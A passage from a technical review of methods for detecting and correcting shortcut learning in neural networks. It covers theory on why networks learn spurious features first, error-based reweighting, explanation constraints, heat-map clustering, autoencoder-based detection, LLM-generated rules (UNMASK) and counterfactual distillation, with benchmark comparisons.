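Error-based methods rest on the assumption that networks learn shortcuts early, and they don't require anyone to decide whether a particular feature is a shortcut. In *Learning from Failure*, Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) observed that networks rely on a shortcut only when it is easier to learn than the intended feature, and that they rely on it most early in training.

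*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, June 2026) proves a version of this for one artificial task. Each input is a list of d numbers, all +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they are the same, a rule called exclusive or (XOR). The third number is the shortcut, which equals the label except in a fraction λ of the examples. The remaining numbers are noise. Neither of the first two numbers predicts the label on its own, so the network has to combine them, whereas it can use the shortcut by itself. The network has two layers and trains by gradient descent on fresh examples at every step.

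At first, the weights for the shortcut and for XOR both grow in proportion to their size, but the shortcut has a head start of roughly √d, ignoring logarithmic factors. By the end of this short phase, the network's answers depend almost entirely on the shortcut. It then becomes confident about the typical examples, which therefore contribute little to further learning, and the weights for XOR almost stop growing. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that, with high probability, the accuracies after training satisfy

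$$\text{Acc}_{\text{typical}}\ge 1-d^{-C},\qquad \text{Acc}_{\text{exceptions}}\le d^{-C}$$

for a constant C. For large d, the network gets nearly every typical example right and nearly every exception wrong. This happens even with about as much training data as a network needs to learn XOR when there is no shortcut.

The full theorem requires λ to be much smaller than 1/log d, so the exceptions become vanishingly rare as d grows. For a constant share of exceptions, the proof covers only the early phase. LaBonte and Muthukumar study the rest through simulations and an idealised model of a single neuron, in which the weight for XOR grows at the rate

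$$2\lambda(1-\lambda)\log\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$$

This is 0.28 with 5% exceptions and 0.09 with 1%, so XOR takes about three times as long to overtake the shortcut with 1%. In the simulations, the network could learn XOR when exceptions were common enough, but it never fully forgot the shortcut.

Just Train Twice needs only the early phase of training. The first network has to train at least until that phase ends, when its errors are almost exactly the exceptions, because before then its errors may have little to do with them. This supports error-based methods, and it doesn't require exceptions to be extremely rare.

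However, the proof applies only to a narrow setting in which there is one shortcut, every label is correct, and no example is repeated in training, so the network cannot memorise the exceptions. The proof also assumes that the shortcut is the simpler feature. The same data could arise if the third number caused the label, with some errors, and the first two numbers merely reflected the label. Gradient descent would still learn the third number first, but that number would then be the core feature.

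*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) states its assumption as an inequality. In its model, the network initially learns the shortcut faster if

$$\beta_s(2\alpha-1)>\beta_c$$

where $\beta_s$ and $\beta_c$ are the strengths of the shortcut and the core feature, and α is how often the shortcut agrees with the label. With agreement of 95%, the shortcut has to be at least 1.11 times as strong as the core feature, and with 75% it has to be twice as strong.

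### When the shortcut is not learned first

Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, made datasets in which they could set the difficulty of both the shortcut and the core feature. In some datasets, each feature was a parity function, which multiplies several numbers together, so a network gains little from learning only part of it. A network typically learned an easy parity shortcut suddenly, long before a harder core feature, and Just Train Twice found the exceptions to the shortcut well. In other datasets, each feature was a staircase function, which adds up $x_1$, $x_1x_2$, $x_1x_2x_3$ and so on, so a network can learn it step by step. The network then learned both features at the same time, even though the shortcut had fewer steps.

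Error-based methods failed on the staircase data. Qiu and colleagues measured the overlap between the inferred and true exceptions by dividing the number of examples in both sets by the number in either. The score never reached 0.5. A method can still help when its score is low, as the estimated error set on Waterbirds in the previous section did with a score of only about 0.31. But repeating the inferred exceptions did not improve worst-group accuracy on the staircase data, or on images that paired harder shortcuts with harder core features. Qiu and colleagues conclude that the usual benchmarks are biased towards shortcuts that are much simpler than the core feature.

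When colour is the core feature in the coloured digits dataset, the shortcut is the digit's shape. The shortcut is then probably harder to learn than the core feature, since recognising a shape presumably takes more learning than telling red from green. An ordinary network reached 80.1% accuracy on new images. EIIL treated the network's reliance on colour as an error, and accuracy fell to 17.8%. Colour was also the more reliable feature in training, so the difference in difficulty may not be the only cause of these results.

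### A shortcut without exceptions

Qiu and colleagues also calculated how much a shortcut slows down the learning of the core feature. Once a network has learned a shortcut that agrees with the label in a fraction ρ of the examples, the gradient for the core feature shrinks to 4ρ(1 − ρ) of its normal size. The gradient falls to 19% of its normal size when the shortcut agrees 95% of the time, 4% when it agrees 99% of the time, and zero when it always agrees. With unlimited fresh data, their networks eventually learned the core feature perfectly even at 99% agreement.

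The problem at 100% is deeper than slow learning. Suppose that one model uses the core feature, another uses the shortcut, and they give the same output on every training example. Then for any weights $w_i$,

$$\sum_i w_i\,\ell(f_{\text{core}}(x_i),y_i)=\sum_i w_i\,\ell(f_{\text{shortcut}}(x_i),y_i)$$

When two models give the same outputs on every training example, reweighting the examples cannot favour either one. Just Train Twice therefore can't help, because it upweights the examples its first model gets wrong, and the training data contains no counterexamples to upweight. Group DRO can't help either, even with perfect group labels. A mask still works because its penalty depends on the models' input gradients, which can differ even when their outputs agree.

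Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, describe chest X-rays that barely distinguish a collapsed lung from its treatment. Many of the patients with a collapsed lung already have a thin drain in the chest to treat it, so a network may learn to recognise the drain and then miss untreated patients. They report that existing methods for improving robustness, including group DRO and Just Train Twice, fail when the training data give so little indication of which feature to use.

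Their own method, DivDis, adds unlabelled images from the conditions in which people will use the network. It trains one network with two output layers, or heads. Both heads have to fit the training labels, but their answers on the new images should be statistically independent. If the heads only had to disagree, one could use the same feature as the other and give the opposite answers. If all the training images show cows on grass and camels on sand, one head might learn the animals and the other the backgrounds.

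A person then labels a few of the new images on which the heads disagree most, such as a cow in the desert, and keeps the head that gets more of them right. In experiments where the shortcut matched every training label, DivDis with 4 such labels did better than two fine-tuning methods with 128. The person doesn't need to know about the shortcut, but somebody has to collect images in which the two features point to different labels, and each head has to rely on a different one of those features.

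Lee and colleagues also suggest choosing between the heads by looking at their heat maps, which requires no new labels. Ross and colleagues similarly propose letting an expert choose among several models. Looking at heat maps would work if the shortcut were a grass background, but not if it were a trace that nobody can see.

### What an explanation constraint buys

Much of the theory about explanation supervision concerns a different benefit, the amount of labelled data that it saves. Pukdee, Sam and colleagues (2023), in *Learning with Explanation Constraints*, treat a human explanation as a limit on which models are allowed. A function φ measures how far a model violates the constraint on an example, and $\mathcal{H}_\tau$ is the set of models whose average violation is at most τ. Training selects the model with the fewest errors on n labelled examples among those that satisfy the constraint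 on k annotated ones. With probability at least 1 − δ, its error rate on new data satisfies

$$\text{err}(h)\le \text{err}(h^*_{\tau-\varepsilon_k})+2R_n(\mathcal{H}_{\tau+\varepsilon_k})+2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Here $h^*$ is the best model that the constraint allows. $R_n$ is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a set of models can fit random labels. The allowance $\varepsilon_k$ reflects that people checked the constraint on only k examples. A tighter constraint leaves a smaller set of models, which lowers $R_n$, so training needs fewer labelled examples for the same guarantee.

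For linear models whose inputs are spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions, Pukdee and colleagues calculate the saving when an explanation gives the direction of the model's weights to within an angle τ. The usual bound on $R_n$ is then multiplied by

$$p\sin\tau+\frac{1-p}{2},\qquad p=\text{erf}\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{d}\,\sin\tau}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

With 784 inputs and an angle of 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees), this factor is 0.10. Since the bound also shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of n, about 1% as many labelled examples are enough to reach the same bound. But an explanation this precise describes the model almost completely.

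A mask usually reduces the number of labelled examples needed by much less. In the same linear setting, forcing the weights of the marked inputs to zero reduces that number in proportion to the share of inputs marked. A relevance mask that excludes three quarters of the pixels cuts it by 75%. An irrelevance mask over the grey square in Decoy MNIST, which covers 16 of 784 pixels, cuts it by only 2%, even though the mask restored test accuracy in the actual experiment.

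The reduction is so small because the theorem concerns new data from the same distribution as the training data, where the shortcut still works. On such data, forbidding the shortcut can even raise the error of the best allowed model. We can conclude that the constraint will help once the shortcut fails only if we know that the feature it excludes is the shortcut. The theory assumes that annotators or another model have supplied the constraint. If the constraint is wrong or too tight, it can exclude every good model.

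Pukdee and colleagues also tested imperfect explanations on YouTube comments and Yelp reviews, using simple rules written by experts, such as that the word "delicious" indicates a positive review. Their method had the highest accuracy in most settings. A rule like this could itself be a shortcut, since a reviewer may write that the food was not delicious. The bound improves by the same amount for a given reduction in the set of models, whether or not the rule is sound.

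### How much a worst case matters

An obvious objection to the impossibility theorem is that it shows only that another world could have produced the same data, not that such a world is likely. People learn from experience even though some strange world would also fit it. Backgrounds are often easier to learn than birds, and the CelebA results in the previous section show that methods that assume the shortcut is easier to learn can work without group labels.

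In a more specific reply to Lin and colleagues, Chen and colleagues argue that identification becomes possible again if the same feature is the stronger predictor in every environment, which they think is realistic in many cases. This condition excludes the mushroom example, where colour is a stronger predictor than spots in one forest and a weaker one in the other. But it doesn't exclude Lin and colleagues' own example, where the feature that matches 85% of the time is consistently the stronger one in both worlds, but is the shortcut in one and the core feature in the other. A method also needs a way to determine whether the stronger feature is the one to keep. Chen and colleagues' method uses an assistant model for this, which has to be sensitive to changes in the environment.

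How often an assumption has to be true depends on how much harm it does when it is false. On the coloured digits, EIIL scored 52.7 points higher than ERM when shape was the core feature and 62.3 points lower when colour was. It would beat ERM on average if the assumption held in more than 54% of such cases. That may well be true of many kinds of data, but we can't establish it from the benchmarks if they favour simple shortcuts, as Qiu and colleagues argue.

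But someone with a single dataset can't rely on an average, and they can't tell from the training data whether EIIL has found the core feature or the shortcut. Its training accuracy was 72.5% in the first case and 74.0% in the second.

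## Letting software propose candidate shortcuts for people to judge

Hardly anyone would guess that a photograph's zoom level predicts the quality of the lemon in it, but anyone who saw a model judging lemons by zoom level would know that something was wrong. Several methods therefore use software to search a dataset or a trained model for features that predict the label. People then only have to decide which of those features belong to the task.

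This doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem, because the person's judgment adds information that the data lack. The user study of explanations suggests that people often fail to recognise a shortcut from one model's explanations, so a lot depends on how the software presents the candidates.

### Training another model on different evidence

The series of models from which Ross and colleagues would let an expert choose is an early method of this kind, which they called find-another-explanation. After training an ordinary network, it masks the parts of each training example where that network has its largest input gradients, trains a new network with the usual penalty, and repeats the process:

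$$A_0=0,\qquad A_{i+1}=A_i\cup M_c(g_i)$$

Here $g_i$ are the gradients of network i, and $M_c$ marks every gradient that is at least c times as large as the largest one. With c = 0.67, a common choice in the experiments, $M_c$ typically marked 2–5% of the gradients. The mask only grows, so each network has to avoid the main evidence used by any earlier network. The process ends when accuracy falls or the explanations stop changing.

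On Toy Color, the first network used the corners and the second used the top row. The third did no better than guessing, as it should, because the images contain only two rules. On Decoy MNIST, a single repetition restored test accuracy to that of a network trained without the grey squares, although nobody had marked a square. On Iris-Cancer, the later networks relied less on the flower measurements and did better on test data that lacked those measurements.

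The procedure can also lead networks back to a shortcut. By the last repetition on Decoy MNIST, some networks had started using the squares again. This may be because the mask eventually covers much of the digit as well as the square, so the penalty no longer discourages using one more than the other.

No expert took part in these experiments, and Ross and colleagues measured success on test data where the shortcuts they had planted failed. Without such data, an expert would have to judge the networks by their explanations, because training accuracy can be higher for a worse network, as it was on Iris-Cancer. A doctor would immediately reject petal length as evidence about a tumour. But on a set of newsgroup posts about atheism and Christianity, a single network reasonably associated "church" with Christianity, but also associated "edu" with atheism, which is unreasonable, and "freedom" with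 atheism, which is debatable. An expert may therefore have to choose among several networks that are each partly right.

DivDis, the 2022 method of Lee and colleagues from the previous section, develops the same idea, but its two heads must differ in their answers on new images instead of in their gradients. This is stricter because two networks could have large gradients on different patches of bamboo and still both be recognising the background, so their answers would mostly agree. Find-another-explanation has the advantage of needing no new images.

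### Sorting heat maps into strategies

A person who inspects heat maps one at a time may never come across an image that contains the shortcut. In 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which sorts the heat maps of a whole dataset into clusters so that a person has to look at only a few examples from each. They used it to discover that a network recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the photograph.

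Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, explain the procedure and test it independently. It first calculates a heat map $h_i$ for every image and links each heat map to its nearest neighbours, with a similarity of

$$s_{ij}=\exp\left(-\frac{\|h_i-h_j\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The constant σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. Spectral clustering, a standard technique, then uses these links to give each image a short list of coordinates, placing images with similar heat maps close together. If a network recognises some zeros by their shape and others by their red colour, the zeros should form two clusters. The heat maps can also come from a deeper layer of the network, where colour and shape may be easier to separate than in the pixels they share.

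Delzer and Bender tried this on five image datasets with known shortcuts. They made two versions of each dataset except Follicles, which was too small. In the first version, the shortcut matched the label in 98% of the images in each class. In the second, the shortcut was evenly split in one class and almost constant in the other. Each version had 1,000 images, with ten in each minority group.

| Dataset | Core feature | Shortcut | Versions with usable clusters |
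|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | Brightness of a red square | Brightness of the background | 2 of 2 |
| CelebA, smiling | Smile | Opacity of an added watermark | 1 of 2 |
| CelebA, blond | Hair colour | Gender | 0 of 2 |
| Camelyon17 | Signs of cancer in tissue | Colour cast from the hospital's equipment | 1 of 2 |
| Follicles | Layers of cells around an ovarian follicle | Size of the follicle | 1 of 1 |

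Some of these clusters are hardly usable. In the smiling dataset, 30 images of people who weren't smiling were clustered as having an opaque watermark, but only six of them had one. Automatic clustering almost never worked, so the researchers plotted the images in two dimensions and drew the boundaries by hand. They also had to try many settings, and they doubt that someone who didn't already know the shortcut could have found the same clusters.

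Two of their failures look more encouraging to someone searching for unknown shortcuts. On Camelyon17, the method grouped images with a black bar across them, which by chance occurred in only one class. On the blond dataset, it often grouped people by background colour. Delzer and Bender count both as distractions from the shortcut they had chosen, and they had no labels to check how much either affected the network. But these are the only cases in the study where the method produced a candidate shortcut the researchers hadn't been looking for.

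### Varying one property at a time

A heat map shows where the evidence is, so it helps little with a property like gender or zoom level. In *Shortcut Detection with Variational Autoencoders*, Müller, Roschmann and colleagues (2023) instead show people what happens to an image when one property changes.

A variational autoencoder has two parts. An encoder compresses each image into a few numbers (10 or 32 here), and a decoder reconstructs the image from them. The variant that Müller and colleagues used encourages each number to represent a separate property, such as brightness or position. They rank the numbers by how well they separate the classes. One measure is the largest distance between the distributions of a number in any two classes. For the other, they train a linear classifier on the numbers and add up the sizes of the weights that it gives to each one:

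$$\text{pred}(z_j)=\sum_c|\theta_{jc}|$$

Here $\theta_{jc}$ is the weight that connects number j to class c. For each of the highest-ranked numbers, Müller and colleagues take some images and vary that number from its lowest to its highest value while holding the others fixed. The decoder turns the results into a row of pictures. For the lemons, the pictures zoomed in or out, and close-ups were associated with bad quality. They believe nobody had reported this shortcut before.

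| Dataset | Shortcut | Rank by distance | Rank by weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lemon Quality | Zoom level | 1 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| COVID-19 X-rays | Position of the patient | 1 of 32 | 2 of 32 |
| Coloured digits | Colour | 1 of 32 | 1 of 32 |
| Waterbirds | Background | 2 of 32 | 3 of 32 |
| CelebA | Gender | 3 of 32 | 3 of 32 |
| ASVspoof (speech recordings) | Silence at the start | 2 of 32 | 2 of 32 |

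They conclude that a person has to review only the top three. That number comes from datasets where they could identify the shortcut afterwards, and in at least four of the six the shortcut was already well known. Waterbirds and CelebA therefore show that the software can rank a known shortcut at the top of the list. The lemons are better evidence that a person can recognise an unexpected one. On CelebA, the method also had an advantage over heat maps, which highlighted hair, foreheads and eyes but didn't make it obvious that gender mattered.

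Müller and colleagues argue that a person has to judge the candidate shortcuts, because a model learns only from statistics and has hardly any information about the world beyond its dataset. They contrast their approach with Chroma-VAE, which first trains a classifier on one part of the compressed representation to isolate the shortcut there, then trains the final classifier on the rest. Chroma-VAE saves the person's time, but it could presumably also discard a core feature that is easy to learn.

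The pictures can be hard to read because the autoencoder reliably separates properties only if they vary independently, and a shortcut by definition varies with the label. In one row of COVID-19 X-rays, the patient's position and the appearance of the lungs changed together. The person has to work out which change matters, and might approve the number because the lungs look different. The method also examines only the dataset, so it can't show whether a particular model uses the shortcut.

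### Rules that people can read

In text, software can write a candidate shortcut as a rule that a computer can run and a person can understand. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, do this with large language models and then test whether a classifier depends on each rule. On MNLI, the dataset of sentence pairs, the process has five steps:

1. GPT-4o reads 5,000 training examples in batches of 40, without their labels, and suggests surface patterns that aren't logically necessary for the task. It describes each pattern in words and as a line of code, such as a check for "never" or "no" in the second sentence. This produced 625 candidates.
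2. The software removes duplicates, and a second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks whether each line of code does what its description claims. This left 172 rules.
3. A statistical test keeps rules that are associated with a label in one part of the data and again in a part held back for checking. After merging rules that tend to apply to the same examples, the researchers kept the top ten.
4. The next test uses examples where the rule applies but the label contradicts it. If a classifier relies on negation as a sign of contradiction, it should wrongly answer "contradiction" more often on these examples than on examples without negation.
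5. GPT-4o rewrites examples to remove the pattern while preserving the right answer. The code confirms that the pattern has gone, and Qwen3-32B checks the answer. The classifier counts as using the rule if its probability for the associated label falls by more than 3 percentage points on average and the fall is statistically significant.

The fourth step isn't conclusive on its own, because sentences with negation may also differ in other ways. All ten rules passed this step for both classifiers tested, BERT and RoBERTa. Nine passed the fifth step for BERT, and six for RoBERTa. The table lists some of the rules. The odds ratio is the odds of the label when the rule applies, divided by the odds when it doesn't.

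| Rule | Associated label | Odds ratio | Change in probability after removal | Classifiers found to use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Second sentence follows | 3.5 | −15.0 points | Both |
| Negation in the second sentence | Contradiction | 2.9 | −7.9 points | Both |
| Second sentence over 1.5 times as long | Neither | 3.3 | −11.1 points | Both |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are", then "no" or "none" | Contradiction | 5.4 | −6.8 points | BERT only |
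| "Always", "all" or "every", then "never", "none" or "no" | Contradiction | 10.0 | −7.4 points | Neither |

A strong correlation in the data doesn't guarantee that a model relies on it. Ravuru and Srivastava cite the last row as evidence of this, but the evidence is weak. The classifiers may well use the rule in that row, since the change in probability was nearly as large as for simple negation. The test failed because only 27 rewritten examples were available, and Ravuru and Srivastava estimate that it had a 34% chance of detecting an effect of the size they observed.

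Language models do the judging in this process. Ravuru and Srivastava chose BERT and RoBERTa because earlier research had established which shortcuts each one uses. GPT-4o was probably also trained on papers about the shortcuts in MNLI, which researchers have discussed since 2018. Finding these known shortcuts again is therefore a useful check on the software, but not a blind test. A person did audit 100 of the rewritten examples from MNLI and CivilComments, and found that 94 had kept the right answer.

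The rules can also replace group labels. On CivilComments, the researchers grouped comments by whether each rule applied and retrained BERT's last layer on balanced groups. Worst-group accuracy rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, about the same as the 70.1% that Kirichenko and colleagues reached with human group labels. Balancing the classes alone also helps on this dataset, so comparing the rules with other rules is more informative. With the same retraining, grouping by single words that predict the label gave 64.8%, or 68.2% after the statistical test. Those words were all insults, while six of the ten UNMASK rules contained names of religions, races or other identities.

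A different correction method reversed this result. It trains the classifier alongside a simple model that uses only the rules, so the classifier gains less from learning them. Worst-group accuracy was 66.0% with the UNMASK rules and 69.3% with single words. The UNMASK version wrongly flagged fewer harmless comments that mention an identity, but missed more abuse aimed at the same groups.

On MNLI, retraining the last layer didn't help. The best method there raised BERT's accuracy from 52.4% to 65.0% on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed so that shared words are misleading.

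### Asking only whether the class has changed

Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) requires even less of people, because they don't have to recognise a shortcut. An image generator makes small changes to a training image until the biased network switches its answer, for instance from "not smiling" to "smiling". A teacher, normally a human expert, then labels the altered image. The software adds the image to the training data with its original label if the person still isn't smiling, and discards it otherwise. The network then continues training on the enlarged dataset.

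Suppose the generator made the watermark more opaque and left the mouth unchanged. The teacher answers "not smiling", as they would for any other photograph, which adds an example to the dataset where the watermark is misleading. The teacher doesn't need to mention the watermark or work out why the network changed its answer. The method therefore needs no group labels, and it can work even when the shortcut matches every training label, because the generator produces the missing exceptions.

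Delzer and Bender compared CFKD with four methods that do need group labels. Two were last-layer retraining and group DRO. The other two belong to a family called ClArC, which first looks for the direction in a network's activations that corresponds to the shortcut. A simple way to find it is to take the images of one class and subtract the average activation of those without the shortcut from the average of those with it. Projective ClArC removes this direction from the activations. Right-reason ClArC adds a penalty to the loss,

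$$L_{\text{RR}}=(g\cdot v)^2$$

where v is the direction and g is the gradient of the network's output with respect to the activations. This is much like the 2017 explanation penalty, except that it applies to a direction inside the network instead of to marked pixels.

The researchers ran these four methods once with true group labels and, where the heat-map clusters were usable, once with labels from those clusters. The table averages their results, which are based on the mean of the four groups' accuracies.

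| Method | True labels, all 9 versions | True labels, 5 versions with clusters | Cluster labels, same 5 versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 64.7% | 63.7% | – |
| Last-layer retraining | 68.8% | 69.6% | 65.7% |
| Group DRO | 71.3% | 71.0% | 70.2% |
| Projective ClArC | 75.2% | 77.6% | 74.3% |
| Right-reason ClArC | 78.9% | 79.1% | 75.8% |
| CFKD (no group labels) | 84.1% | 85.0% | – |

CFKD had the highest accuracy on six of the nine versions. On one version of Camelyon17, it did not change average group accuracy, and accuracy on the worst group fell from 42.1% to 36.2%. Last-layer retraining did best on that version.

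The comparison favours CFKD because its teacher was a network rather than a person. The researchers had trained this network on balanced images, which they could assemble only because they knew the shortcut. The network is a reasonable substitute for somebody who can recognise a smile, but perhaps less so for an expert who has to judge thousands of artificially altered tissue samples (the researchers generated four altered images for each original). Bender also helped to develop CFKD, although the study includes results unfavourable to it.

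The conditions were also unusually hard for the other methods. Group DRO started from a network that had already learned the shortcut, and last-layer retraining mostly used 32 images that the network often already classified perfectly. Each minority group usually had two validation images, so its accuracy could only be 0%, 50% or 100%, which made choosing settings by it close to guesswork. On Squares, where the cluster labels were almost perfect, right-reason ClArC scored 79.6% with true labels and 86.8% with cluster labels in one version. Better labels can't explain that difference, so small gaps in the table mean little.

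### Removing features inside a language model

In 2024, Marks and colleagues applied a similar idea to the internal features of language models. In their method, SHIFT, people judge what a classifier's internal features respond to and remove the ones that are irrelevant to the task. Suppose a classifier distinguishes nurses from professors by their biographies, and one of its features responds to "she" and "her". A person who reads examples of text that activates that feature can reject it without having suspected beforehand that gender would matter.

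Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, applies this to unwanted generalisation. It removes the model's internal directions for an unwanted concept during fine-tuning, so the model has less opportunity to learn to use them. This could help when the data alone can't separate a task from a persona, as in the fine-tuning example in the first section.

Even when people correctly judge a feature to be a shortcut, it may not be possible to remove it cleanly. Delzer and Bender point out that projective ClArC preserves accuracy only if the shortcut and the core features lie in roughly perpendicular directions. If training continues in the layers before the removal, the network may also learn to represent the shortcut in a new direction. When Ravuru and Srivastava used a method called LEACE to erase the directions for BERT's shortcuts on MNLI, accuracy on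 ordinary MNLI examples fell by about 15 percentage points.

### Missing candidates and wrong verdicts

A person can't reject a candidate shortcut that the software never proposes. UNMASK needs a rule that fits in a line of code, which excludes shortcuts such as topic and writing style. On CivilComments, it found six of the eight identities that human annotators had labelled, but missed "male" and "female". Ravuru and Srivastava also searched for shortcuts in RewardBench2, a collection of preferred and rejected answers for testing reward models, which score the output of language models. In the section on following precise instructions, none of the 95 candidates passed the statistical test. They acknowledge that there could have been no shortcut or that their rules couldn't express it, so an empty list can be falsely reassuring.

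Other candidates are hard to judge because people can't interpret them. Heat maps from deep layers may form neat clusters, but people can't see what they highlight. CFKD could avoid this problem in principle, because the teacher only has to say that the class hasn't changed, even if the change itself is invisible. But its generator is designed to avoid barely visible changes, since these tend to exploit quirks of the network rather than show what it has learned. The generator might therefore avoid changing a trace left by an X-ray machine.

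Finally, the judge can be wrong. UNMASK lists insults such as "idiot" and "stupid" as a shortcut for toxicity, and removing them changed BERT's answers more than removing any other pattern. Many people would say that insults are part of what makes a comment toxic, but the process has no step at which a person could object. The software has a check meant to spare legitimate evidence. On film reviews, it found that BERT didn't depend on any of the sentiment words it tested, and Ravuru and Srivastava take this as a sign that the check works. But GPT-4o had to remove a word like "superb" while keeping the review positive. It would often do so by choosing another positive word, so even a classifier that only counted positive words would pass.

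The safety answers in RewardBench2 are similarly hard to judge. Apologetic refusals there had an odds ratio of 161. A ratio that high suggests a shortcut, but refusing may be the right response to a harmful request, so somebody has to decide whether a reward model should learn from the refusal, the apology or neither.

People judging a candidate shortcut sometimes need an option other than "relevant" or "irrelevant". Ross and colleagues describe a model that predicted which pneumonia patients would have to return to hospital. It had learned to associate asthma with lower risk, because the patients with asthma had received better care. A doctor would recognize this as dangerous, since asthma makes pneumonia more serious. But masking asthma would also be a mistake, because the model should use it as a sign of higher risk.
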